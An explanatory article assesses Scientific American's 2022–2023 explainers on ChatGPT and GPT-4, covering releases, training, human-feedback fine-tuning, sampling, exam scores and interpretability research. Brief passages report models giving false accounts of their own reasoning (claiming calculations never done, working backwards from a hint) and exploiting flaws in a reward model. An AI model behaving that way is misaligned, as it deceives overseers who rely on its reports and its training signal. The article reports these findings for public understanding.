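# Sophie Bushwick's Scientific American explainers on ChatGPT, GPT-4 and how large language models work

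## The articles and podcasts, and the releases they explained

Between December 2022 and October 2023, Scientific American published two articles and five podcast episodes in which its technology editor, Sophie Bushwick, and her colleagues explained ChatGPT and the software behind it to general readers. OpenAI had released ChatGPT to the public at the end of November 2022. Google, Microsoft and Meta followed with similar products, and the magazine covered each round of releases as it happened.

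Bushwick ran the magazine's daily technology news and also wrote, produced podcasts and hosted videos, according to WPR's profile. She later became senior news editor at New Scientist, and the radio programme Science Friday once introduced her by that title. She is now a freelance science journalist and editor in New York, according to Science Friday's current biography.

A large language model, or LLM, is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it generate text. A chatbot is the interface through which a user talks to such a model. GPT, short for generative pretrained transformer, is OpenAI's name for its series of language models, and the transformer is the design they share. ChatGPT is a chatbot that can run on models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The earliest of the seven pieces blurs this distinction, comparing ChatGPT with other chatbots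 in one sentence and with other language models a few lines later. By April 2023 Bushwick was telling listeners that the chatbot was just the interface to GPT-3.5. Readers now need the distinction because a fault someone found in "ChatGPT" could belong to either model, depending on the month and whether that person was paying.

### The seven pieces

The series opened with *ChatGPT Explains Why AIs like ChatGPT Should Be Regulated*, an article by Bushwick and Madhusree Mukerjee, a senior editor at the magazine. It dates from December 2022, when the news site RightsTech reposted a paragraph of it. Bushwick alone wrote *What the New GPT-4 AI Can Do*. The newsletter Research Rundown dates that article to 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI announced the model.

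The rest are episodes of "Tech, Quickly", a technology strand of the magazine's podcast "Science, Quickly". Bushwick recorded *What You Need to Know about GPT-4* in April 2023 with Kelso Harper, a multimedia editor. *Why We're Worried about Generative AI*, with the producer Tulika Bose, followed in May, the week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before Congress. In July she talked to George Musser, a contributing editor, for *Should We Care About AI's Emergent Abilities?*. Lauren Leffer, the magazine's technology reporting fellow, joined her for the last two, *The State of Large Language Models* in early autumn and *Generative AI Models Are Sucking Up Data from All Over the Internet*, about training data, in October.

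Bushwick's author page at Scientific American lists a few later items, including one on software that detects pain in cats, but no further explainers on language models.

In April and May, Bushwick did most of the explaining, while Harper and Bose asked the questions a listener might ask. In July she took the listener's part while Musser explained how the models work, and in October Leffer explained training data. The early autumn episode is more of a shared news round-up. Musser gave much of the explanation of emergent abilities that a reader might remember as Bushwick's.

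### The releases

Bushwick gave her fullest account of the releases in May. She said that some of the basic principles behind GPT-4 came out of Google, but that Google did not want to share its work and kept its own language models secret. Then ChatGPT became available to everyone and its use grew rapidly. Microsoft put a version of the software into its search engine, Bing. To stay competitive, Google had to show that it could do the same.

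This is broadly right about products but somewhat unfair about research. Google's researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Google did hold back a chatbot that the public could try.

ChatGPT took almost everyone by surprise, as Fortune (2023) reported, but people who followed the field had known for at least a year that something called GPT-4 was coming. Speculation about GPT-4 grew so wild after ChatGPT's success that Altman tried to lower expectations, calling the rumour mill "a ridiculous thing". Before GPT-4 came out, Google unveiled its chatbot, Bard, and Microsoft announced its plans for Bing, both in the same week of February 2023. Science Friday aired a broadcast on generative AI (programs that produce text, images or other material) that week. When Bushwick wrote about GPT-4 in March, she could name Bard and Meta's language model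 LLaMA as competitors.

OpenAI first offered GPT-4 to businesses, which could build it into their own software, and to ChatGPT Plus subscribers. Bushwick reported that the subscription cost $20 a month and let users choose between a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 and one running on GPT-4. She added that anyone who wanted to talk with the new model would have to subscribe, which was not quite right. A headline in the reading list for The Verge's *GPT-4 is coming for your work tools* (2023), a podcast episode from the day after her article, reported that Bing's chatbot had been secretly running GPT-4, so some people had used the model before its release without knowing it.

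Subscribers also got less at first than the March article might have led them to expect. Bushwick called GPT-4's ability to work with images perhaps its most significant change, but Leffer could not report until autumn that the public versions of ChatGPT and Bard accepted pictures and speech. Google offered the feature for free, while OpenAI limited it to people paying $20.

By that point companies were releasing products faster than a podcast could cover them. Bushwick and Leffer learned minutes before recording that Amazon would train a language model on data including conversations with Alexa, its voice assistant. Google had begun to let users connect Bard to their Gmail, Drive and YouTube accounts, which Bushwick described as an attempt to make it an all-in-one digital assistant. Meta was introducing a set of chatbots for Instagram and WhatsApp. One was a general assistant, others were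 designed for specific roles, such as travel agent, and some used the faces of celebrities like Snoop Dogg and Paris Hilton. Bushwick had not tried these and thought they sounded "pretty freaky".

Leffer, however, said that the number of people using ChatGPT fell by about 10 per cent in June 2023, another 10 per cent in July and about 3 per cent in August. She said the prevailing theory was that school holidays had caused the decline. She did not give a source for the numbers, and three summer months are too few to tell a holiday dip from a loss of interest.

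In May, Bushwick raised a broader concern about the race between AI companies. Only a few companies have the resources to train a very large model. Many of them had let outside researchers study their models, and she gave LLaMA as an example. Such access helps people understand how the programs work and find their flaws, but competition was now giving companies a reason to end it. If they did, she argued, they would gain even more control over the field. Her worry already had some basis, since OpenAI had declined in March to say how it built GPT-4.

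### The interview with ChatGPT

The December 2022 article is unusual in the series because ChatGPT, its subject, generated most of the text. Bushwick and Mukerjee gave the program eight prompts and printed its responses, which they trimmed because many were long and repetitive. In a warning at the top, they wrote that ChatGPT predicts which word should follow the last and cannot think for itself. They advised readers to take its answers "with a grain of salt" because it could produce false information with apparent confidence.

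The editors began by asking for an editorial about the regulation of ChatGPT in the style of their magazine, and the output looks like one. It warns that people may use the program to impersonate others or spread misinformation. It suggests that users disclose when they are using it, that companies put safeguards in place, and that a dedicated body oversee large language models. It also warns that overly strict rules could harm innovation, and concludes that the right amount of regulation depends on the risks. The editors called the essay "thoughtful-sounding", which seems apt, since it says hardly anything that anyone would dispute.

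One follow-up question was whether training the program on the work of human writers raised an ethical problem. The reply was that those writers receive no compensation, and it included two possible remedies, a payment scheme and a rule requiring their consent. Other questions covered misinformation, how to tell machine-written text from a person's, the sources of the program's answers about itself, and its frequent use of the word "human-like". The last prompt, just for fun, was a request for a film-noir gangster, also an AI, who threatens to take a journalist's job.

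The editors asked whether ChatGPT could spread misinformation, and the answer was yes, with fake news articles and impersonation as examples. They then asked about accidental misinformation, and how a person who wanted to change a light bulb could be sure of getting correct instructions. The second answer was that a language model was unlikely to spread misinformation intentionally but might do so by accident, for example if its training data contained errors, and that the user would have to check. The editors inserted a note here that ChatGPT "may be contradicting its previous answer".

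They were right to hedge. The two answers are compatible if the first is read as being about people who deliberately misuse the program and the second as being about the program's own intentions, but the text doesn't draw that distinction. A few questions later, the program's answers were more clearly muddled. Explaining why it had used the term "human-like", it denied having any human-like abilities, then immediately said that its purpose is to generate human-like text. When the editors asked how to recognise text by ChatGPT, the answer kept referring to human-written and machine-written "prompts", although a prompt is what the user types in.

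An interview like this shows what the program will produce in response to a given request, which was useful to readers in December 2022, many of whom had never seen it at work. It is poor evidence of what the program thinks, if it thinks anything, because the reply depends so much on the request. The editors asked for an editorial and got one that recommends regulation. In January 2023 the law firm Morris, Manning & Martin (2023) described how Congressman Ted Lieu had asked for an opening paragraph on why AI should be regulated and got a persuasive case for it. In *Robot Regulations*, a law review article, Henry Perritt instead asked ChatGPT whether it thought the government should regulate it. It replied that it had no personal opinions and summarized both sides. OpenAI may have changed the program between these trials, so the wording of the request may not explain all of the difference.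 Still, the magazine's headline, in which ChatGPT "explains" why it needs regulating, implies that the program holds a position, when that position seems to change with the request.

ChatGPT's factual statements about itself have a different weakness, which is that the editors could not verify them from the conversation alone. Some were correct, including the statement that it could not browse the internet, which was true of ChatGPT in December 2022. When the editors asked what its answers about itself were based on, the reply referred to general information from OpenAI about language models. A program that predicts plausible sentences would produce that reply whether or not it was true, and only OpenAI could have checked it.

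Jonathan May, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Bushwick in March 2023 that he had asked GPT-4 about GPT-4, and it had wrongly replied that there was no such thing and that it was GPT-3. May explained that these models generate the most plausible next word based on their training data, which go out of date, rather than looking up answers in a database. On this view, a model is likely to be least reliable about itself, since most of the text it learned from predates it.

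People who quoted or described the article did not always include the warning at the top. RightsTech reposted the generated editorial's paragraph about nefarious uses and the need for regulation, with the headline and a link but none of the editors' caveats. In the April episode, Harper recalled the piece as a statement from ChatGPT about why it should be regulated. Scientific American returned to the problem in a later episode without Bushwick, *Claude 4 Chatbot Raises Questions about AI Consciousness*. Its host, Rachel Feltman, introduced a chatbot that appeared to believe it might be conscious.

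### Whom the journalists asked

For the GPT-4 article, Bushwick turned to three people outside OpenAI. Annette Vee, an associate professor of English at the University of Pittsburgh, studies how computation and writing intersect. May works on language technology and had tried the model himself. Gary Marcus, a scientist, author and well-known critic of language models, spoke to the magazine shortly before the release, so his doubt that GPT-4 would be less reckless than earlier models was a prediction.

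The article takes OpenAI's account from Altman's tweets, a statement on the company's website, a demonstration and the technical report published with the model, and it quotes no interview with anyone from the company. Bushwick marks this material with phrases such as "OpenAI says" and "OpenAI claims", and she quotes Altman's admission that the model was "still flawed, still limited". Vee and May could judge what they had seen, but part of that was a demonstration OpenAI had designed, and they could not check the exam scores, which the company had produced itself. Better evidence was probably not available two days after the release.

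The podcasts have thinner sourcing, or at least sourcing that listeners cannot see. The April and May episodes are conversations between colleagues, with news clips and recordings of Altman and of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google. In July, Musser drew on his own conversations with researchers but did not name them. The October episode is the exception, because Leffer had interviewed Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, and Meredith Broussard, a data journalist at New York University. She had also asked LAION, the organisation behind a large image database, for comment but got no reply. A Scientific American article on the same subject also quotes Bender.

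The journalists acknowledged that they had a personal stake in two of the subjects they discussed. In the May episode, Bushwick feared that employers would have AI write first drafts and pay human writers less to fix them. She also feared that the magazine would lose readers who now arrive by clicking a link if search engines answered their questions directly. "In our career, I definitely find that scary," she told Bose. The ChatGPT interview five months earlier had ended with a joke about the threat to a journalist's job.

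## How the explainers say a language model is trained and writes

Bushwick gave her shortest account of how a language model is trained and writes in Scientific American's April episode. Researchers build a neural network, a program whose structure is inspired by the brain, and feed it text until it learns which words generally follow which others. It can then generate its own sentences, and people test it and adjust its responses. Computer scientists give the public much the same explanation. In UW News' *Q&A* (2024), Sofia Serrano, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, called a language model "essentially a next-word predictor".

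This is a sound outline. Musser and Leffer filled in parts of it later in 2023, but nobody in the series explained how a prediction becomes an answer or what the human testers do.

### Gathering the text

In Scientific American's October episode, Leffer explained that developers collect text automatically. Web crawlers follow links from page to page and record where everything is, and web scrapers then download it. She said OpenAI had used a crawler called Common Crawl for at least one of its models. Common Crawl is also the name of the non-profit that runs the crawler and of its collection, which holds over 300 billion web pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026).

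Leffer had GPT-3 in mind. OpenAI's researchers described its training data in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They found that unfiltered web text was worse than curated collections, so they filtered Common Crawl down to 410 billion tokens. A token is the unit of text a model handles, usually a word or part of a word. The filtered text made up 60 per cent of the training mix, but training used less than half of the filtered text because the researchers chose to show the model more of their better sources.

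Language models are not trained on the whole internet, although Bushwick remarked in October that people often describe them that way. Crawlers miss a great deal, including most pages behind a login, as Leffer said, and developers discard or never use much of what crawlers find. Paywalls are a less reliable barrier. Ben Zhao, the Chicago computer scientist whom Leffer interviewed, said in Scientific American's *Your Personal Information Is Probably Being Used to Train Generative AI Models* that some crawlers get past them by posing as paying subscribers.

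OpenAI published far less about GPT-4. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company declined to give further details of the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness. Bushwick quoted all this in the March article and attributed the secrecy to competition. That reading is reasonable, but OpenAI also cited safety and did not rank the two reasons.

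Leffer told listeners that the report offered "literally no details" about the training process or the data. This slightly overstates the omission, because OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 is a transformer trained to predict the next token, and that its data was partly public, such as internet data, and partly licensed from other companies. It also said that most of the data cut off in September 2021. It did not list the sources or say how much came from each.

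Leffer then inferred that GPT-4 "probably relied, in part, on Common Crawl", because new sources large enough to train such a model are hard to find and the main ones had probably stayed the same since GPT-3. The practice of other developers supports her. Meta's researchers reported in *LLaMA* (2023), a month before GPT-4 came out, that English pages from Common Crawl made up 67 per cent of their training data. OpenAI has not confirmed that GPT-4 was trained on Common Crawl, but Leffer is very likely right.

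Bushwick opened the October episode by saying that training a large model takes lots of text and images "created by actual humans". It still does, but according to *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a help page that OpenAI keeps up to date, the company increasingly also trains on synthetic data generated by its own models.

### Learning to predict

Musser gave the fullest account of training, in Scientific American's July episode. He compared a language model to a phone's autocorrect, though the feature he described, which suggests likely completions, is autocomplete. He said the transformer design lets a model work out what a word means from the words around it. He also contrasted transformers with the old neural networks modelled on our brains, which might confuse anyone who had heard Bushwick in April. A transformer is also a neural network, with layers of artificial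 neurons like its predecessors and added "attention" layers that carry information from one position in the text to another.

He likened training to Mad Libs, the game of filling in missing words. A program that has to complete half a sentence, again and again, would have to pick up grammar, and then some knowledge of the world. This is probably the most useful idea in the series, because it explains why prediction might produce more than parroting. But the Mad Libs comparison doesn't quite fit GPT models, which always predict the next token and see only the text before it. It better fits some other language models, such as Google's BERT, which train on gaps in the middle of a sentence.

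The December 2022 article's phrase "which word should follow the previous one" makes it sound as if the model uses only the previous word, but it uses all the preceding text that fits into its input.

An example with made-up numbers shows what the explainers left out. To continue the words "She put the kettle on the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which runs to tens of thousands. Suppose only four have any chance: "stove" gets 0.60, "hob" 0.20, "table" 0.15 and "moon" 0.05. In training, the text already contains the right answer. If the next word is "hob", the training software scores the prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability "hob" received, −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. Lower scores are better, and a model that had given "hob" 0.90 would have scored 0.11. The software then makes tiny adjustments to the model's weights, the numbers that determine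 its predictions, in the direction that would have lowered the score, so "hob" might get 0.21 next time.

Nobody writes rules about particular subjects, such as kettles, into the software. Its early guesses are close to random, and they improve because it repeats the training step over hundreds of billions of tokens.

### What the human testers do

A network trained only in this way continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Bushwick said that people test the model to "tweak its responses to be more coherent", and Musser said that fine-tuning gets it to hold a dialogue. OpenAI had published the method before ChatGPT existed. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described hiring about 40 contractors and turning GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT.

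The contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the model generated between four and nine answers to each of many other prompts, and a contractor ranked them. The researchers used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. The gap between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer:

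P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts a 73 per cent chance that the contractor would choose A. In the last stage, InstructGPT answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the model produced by the imitation stage made it harder to get high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model.

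The testers supply examples and preferences, and software changes the weights. They do not tweak responses, and coherence is only a small part of what they judge. Contractors preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, even though GPT-3 has 175 billion. Fine-tuning the full-size model took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

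OpenAI used the same technique on GPT-4, with an addition that the explainers did not mention. Copies of GPT-4 checked answers against a written rubric, for example on whether a refusal was appropriate, and supplied part of the reward. The fine-tuning seems to have changed the model's behavior more than its knowledge, since GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions with and without it.

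Altman had called GPT-4 OpenAI's "most capable and aligned" model, and Bushwick's March article defined "aligned" as "designed to follow human ethics". Ouyang and colleagues meant something narrower, a model that acts as the user intends. They wrote that they had fitted GPT-3 to the preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their contractors and themselves, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". Those contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. A model aligned in this narrower sense does not necessarily follow human ethics. InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions, and it generated more toxic text than GPT-3 when a prompt told it to be as biased as possible.

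The gloss has some basis, though. Ouyang and colleagues also wanted their models to be honest and harmless, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse some requests whatever the user intends. The broader sense is still in use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) of checking whether a model is "aligned with human values". But "human ethics" suggests a single agreed code, and nobody had one to train on. It would have been more accurate to say that OpenAI trained GPT-4 to do what users want, within limits the company set.

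The March article is more plainly mistaken about what happens after release. Jonathan May had asked GPT-4 for a sonnet in Petrarch's form and got one in Shakespeare's. Bushwick wrote that such failures help the program develop, since "it can learn from everything that unofficial testers enter into the system". GPT-4 cannot do this, at least not directly, because its weights stay fixed while people use it. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that GPT-4 "does not learn from its experience". If May had typed in Petrarch's rhyme scheme, he might have got a better poem, because the model's output depends on the text it is given, but GPT-4 would have been unchanged for the next user. Musser correctly said in July that language models lack an ongoing capacity to learn.

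Testers' input can affect a later version of the model if OpenAI keeps it and trains on it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* announced that from 1 March 2023, two weeks before the article appeared, the company would no longer train on data sent through its API, which businesses use to connect their own software to a model, unless the customer opted in. The change covered only the API. ForkLog's *OpenAI halts training of GPT on API user data* quoted terms that still let the company use content from its other services, which include ChatGPT.

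The rules are similar now. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (March 2026), the company may train on people's ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, and by default does not train on business customers' data. Bushwick was therefore right that public testing can improve the product, though it does so through later rounds of training that use only some of what people enter.

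### Writing an answer

May's account of GPT-4, in which it writes the most plausible next word each time, leaves out chance. The software usually draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. If it always chose the most plausible one, the same question would always get the same answer. Developers can raise or lower the odds of the most likely tokens with a setting called temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while 0.5 squares each one and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

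| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| stove | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| hob | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| table | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| moon | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer version. If the model gives "stove" a probability of 0.6 and then gives a full stop a probability of 0.5, the chance of getting "stove." at temperature 1 is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30. The software keeps adding tokens this way, without looking up whether the kettle is on the stove, until the model produces one that marks the end of the answer.

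May's point that there is no database of answers is true of the model. Training produces a set of numbers, and OpenAI says its models keep no copies of the training data. But a model can still reproduce some of what it trained on. Leffer mentioned in October that AI generators had produced "very loyal reproductions of copyrighted work". A passage that appears often enough in the data can become so probable that the model reproduces it word for word.

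By July, Musser described a version of ChatGPT that could supplement its language model with an internet search, a short Python program or a maths engine. The software places the search results in the model's input, and the model predicts its answer from the question and the results. It still writes token by token and can misread a page, but the answer no longer depends only on what the weights have absorbed, and the user may get a link to check. Bing's chatbot was already searching the web with GPT-4 when May spoke, so his remark was never true of every product built on the model.

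### Whether the model reasons

Annette Vee, the English professor whom Bushwick interviewed in March, warned that GPT-4 mimics human reasoning well enough to fool people. Internally, she said, "it's not reasoning in any way similar to the way that humans do". She could not examine the model's internal workings, and even OpenAI's researchers could have seen very little of them. The Othello experiment that Musser described in July was an early sign that such networks can contain more than word patterns.

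Better evidence came two years later, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, had released in October 2024. They built a stand-in for the model that was easier to interpret, made of 30 million "features", units that often respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. They traced which features influenced which, then suppressed or added features in the original model to see how its output changed.

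In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had identified the state as an intermediate step, although it also seemed to use a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin.

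The researchers also gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. The researchers had expected the model to improvise until it needed a rhyme. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, they injected a rhyme word they had chosen, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. A model can therefore write one token at a time, as May said, and still prepare for a word several tokens away. Training rewards good predictions but does not specify how the network makes them.

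To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other computed that it must end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its output described the textbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain arithmetic from human explanations and learned to do arithmetic separately.

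Vee's "in any way" looks too strong given these findings. Getting from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas is at least similar to what a person does. The addition result gives her more support, and it also supports her practical warning, since the model's fluent explanation was a poor guide to how it had reached the answer. The study's method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published cases are the ones that worked. The researchers found planned rhymes in about half of the poems. The study also doesn't show what went on inside GPT-4 in 2023.

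Developers have since trained models to write out many steps before they answer. Anthropic gives its Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example and reports that the extra steps often improve the answer. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one. The model can therefore keep an intermediate result or drop a failed approach, which looks much more like a person working through a problem.

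However, the steps a model writes are not always the ones it used. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a problem that required the square root of 0.64, its internal activity matched its written working. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they could find no trace of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that led there, as people also do. Vee's sentence is now out of date, because these models do reason in steps, by methods that resemble ours in some cases and not in others.

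### Pictures and speech

Bushwick reported in March that GPT-4 could take in images but not produce them. She did not explain how a text predictor handles a picture, and OpenAI said only that users could mix text and images in any order. In the usual design, software cuts the picture into small patches, and a network trained on images turns each patch into a list of numbers like those the language model uses for tokens. The model then predicts its answer from both the patches and the words.

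In Scientific American's early autumn episode, Leffer guessed how companies had added pictures and speech to their chatbots, but said "we don't know exactly". She thought they had probably connected a text model to tools they already had, such as programs that transcribe speech or describe images, and then trained the combination on mixed material such as captioned photographs. Bushwick compared the result to Frankenstein's monster, but Leffer preferred "Same potato, new nose", a reference to Mr. Potato Head, the toy with detachable features.

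She was right about speech in ChatGPT. OpenAI said in May 2024 that its voice mode had been a chain of three models, one to transcribe the question, one to answer it in text and one to read the answer aloud. The comparison also fits image systems in which developers attach an image network to a finished language model, though OpenAI has not said whether GPT-4 is one. Image input was also older than the episode implied, since OpenAI had already described GPT-4 as accepting images in March.

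The largest developers have since moved away from this design. Google presented Gemini in December 2023 as multimodal from the start of its training, and OpenAI said it had trained GPT-4o, released in May 2024, as a single network for text, images and sound. OpenAI now describes ChatGPT as learning patterns from text, images, audio and video. Leffer's potato comparison is still a fair description of many smaller, downloadable models, which attach an image network to a language model.

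## What the explainers say GPT-4 can do

In Scientific American's March article, Bushwick described a demonstration in which an OpenAI representative sketched a simple website and gave the drawing to GPT-4, which wrote the code for it. Jonathan May said the result was "very, very simple" but worked pretty well. In the same demonstration, GPT-4 identified what was funny about an image, which Annette Vee said required a grasp of context and social meaning. OpenAI's technical report includes a similar example, a picture of a phone with a bulky monitor plug in its charging port. GPT-4 attributed the joke to the mismatch between the plug and the phone.

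Vee also compared imitations of the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. She found GPT-4's more accurate, but added that an undergraduate might not see why. Her expertise gives the judgement some weight, but she was one reader looking at one demonstration. OpenAI ran a larger comparison, in which people who did not know which model had written which answer preferred GPT-4's on 70.2 per cent of 5,214 prompts from users.

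May asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a phrase whose initials would spell the name of his laboratory, CUTE LAB NAME, and which would also describe his research. GPT-3.5 produced nothing relevant. GPT-4 produced a phrase ending "Bridging NLP, Artificial intelligence And Machine Education", which fits the field (NLP is natural language processing) but has an extra A. May said of the result, "I've seen way worse."

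When he asked for a Petrarchan sonnet, GPT-4 wrote a Shakespearean one, a result that is harder to interpret. Bushwick wrote that GPT-4 was unfamiliar with Petrarch's form, but it may have been trained on plenty of text about the form and still failed to follow the rhyme scheme. Asking it to describe a Petrarchan sonnet would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

Gary Marcus had already warned that it is "always easy to make a demo of something" and hard to turn it into a real product. He expected made-up facts and a poor grasp of the physical world to limit GPT-4's usefulness. The slow public release of image input partly supports his warning. Altman had similarly said that his own product seemed more impressive on first use than after a while.

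### The exams

OpenAI also tested both models on 34 exams, exam sections and problem sets, most written for people. Bushwick wrote in March that GPT-4 "consistently outperformed its predecessor" but did poorly in English. In April she said it got consistently high scores. The table shows selected results from OpenAI's report, with percentiles in brackets.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
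| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 of 400 (about 90th) | 213 (about 10th) |
| LSAT, for law school entry | 163 (about 88th) | 149 (about 40th) |
| GRE Verbal | 169 of 170 (about 99th) | 154 (about 63rd) |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 (about 54th) |
| AP Biology | 5 of 5 (85th–100th) | 4 (62nd–85th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 of 5 (43rd–59th) | 1 (0th–7th) |
| AP English Language | 2 of 5 (14th–44th) | 2 (14th–44th) |
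| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10, a school maths contest | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) | 36 (10th–19th) |
| Codeforces, contest programming | 392 (below 5th) | 260 (below 5th) |
| Leetcode, hard programming problems | 3 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Advanced sommelier theory | 77% | 46% |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on 26 of the 34 tests, tied on seven and did worse on one, so "consistently" is a little strong. It did worse on the AMC 10, where it scored 30 points, the average for random guessing. Bushwick was right about English, where GPT-4 did not improve. She did not mention contest maths and programming, where it did at least as badly. Those subjects matter more to her claim that it was much better at solving problems.

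OpenAI took the questions from public sources, so GPT-4's training data could have included some of them. The company found that a minority were in the data, scored each exam with and without those questions, and reported the lower result. That was a sensible precaution, but outsiders could not check it. *Brain in a Vat* (2023), a paper on what language models lack, points out that as long as training data stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a model has learned a skill or is retrieving an answer from memory.

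### The bar exam percentile

GPT-4's best-known result was on the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. Bushwick told Harper in Scientific American's April episode that GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile. A percentile depends on the comparison group, which neither she nor OpenAI specified.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out where the figure came from. OpenAI's report gives no source, but the researchers who ran the simulated exam mentioned in a footnote that they had used a percentile chart from a recent sitting. The figure fits a chart for the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. Most people who sit the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and they score much lower than first-timers. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates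 were repeaters.

Martínez then compared GPT-4 with other groups. He estimated percentiles for the multiple-choice questions and the written work, which each carry half the marks.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
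| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve, with a first-timers' average of 287.6, about ten points below GPT-4's score. About 31 per cent of first-timers fall below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 beat 62 per cent of all first-timers, so it beat 62 − 31 = 31 of every 69 who passed, which is 45 per cent. (The abstract of his paper gives 48.)

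He also questioned the score itself. In his own multiple-choice trials, GPT-4 got 75.6 per cent correct, close to the original 75.7. But the score varied with the wording of the prompt, from 70.9 per cent for a bare request to 79.5 for a carefully prepared one. The written score is less reliable, because the graders were lawyers without training in marking bar exams. They had no official marking scheme, compared GPT-4's work with sample good answers from Maryland, and at first knew which answers were the model's.

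The original researchers reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. But *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study of training smaller models for the exam, repeats his criticisms. His case against the February comparison looks strong and does not depend on the bell curve, because the July figure comes directly from Illinois data. GPT-4 still passed comfortably and did far better than GPT-3.5, which would have beaten only about 2 per cent of first-timers. Bushwick repeated a figure that most of the press also repeated, but "it would have passed" would have been safer.

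### Two meanings of "emergent"

In April, Bushwick said that GPT-4 had emergent abilities, meaning it could do things it was not trained to do, such as translate and do arithmetic. She then said that other models had shown such abilities once they were large enough. Whether a model was trained for a skill is a separate question from whether the skill appears suddenly or gradually as models get larger.

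In Scientific American's July episode, Musser distinguished abilities that develop because a model is "so ginormous" from abilities that go beyond what a model was trained to do. He used "emergent" for the second kind, but researchers more often mean the first. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) use the word for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. They argue that nobody could therefore predict these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

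Bushwick's examples fit her first definition only loosely. The web is full of translations and worked sums, so a language model can be trained on them without anyone setting it exercises. OpenAI also added part of a standard set of grade-school maths problems to GPT-4's training data. Bushwick raised this sort of objection herself in July, when she told Musser that critics thought the abilities came from the training data. He agreed that one can always trace a response back to the data, but said the novelty lay in how a model combines what it has learned.

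His example was a researcher who had asked a model to draw a unicorn. The model could only write text, so it wrote a program in a graphics language that produced the picture. To do this, it had to combine descriptions of unicorns with knowledge of the language. Wollowski (2024) includes the same test in lecture slides on GPT-4, showing the drawing under the question "What is it?" and conceding that it is better than ChatGPT's attempt. The drawing is good evidence that the model combined the two kinds of knowledge, but without the training data nobody can say how far the program departs from code the model had seen.

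### The Othello network

Musser's other example was an experiment on a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers used a second, tiny network, called a probe, and found a representation of the board inside the first. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, had trained a small GPT-style model on 20 million games made up of random legal moves. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so one move can alter much of the board. The model was given only the names of the squares played, in order, without a board or the rules.

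After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Memory could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers removed all the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the model.

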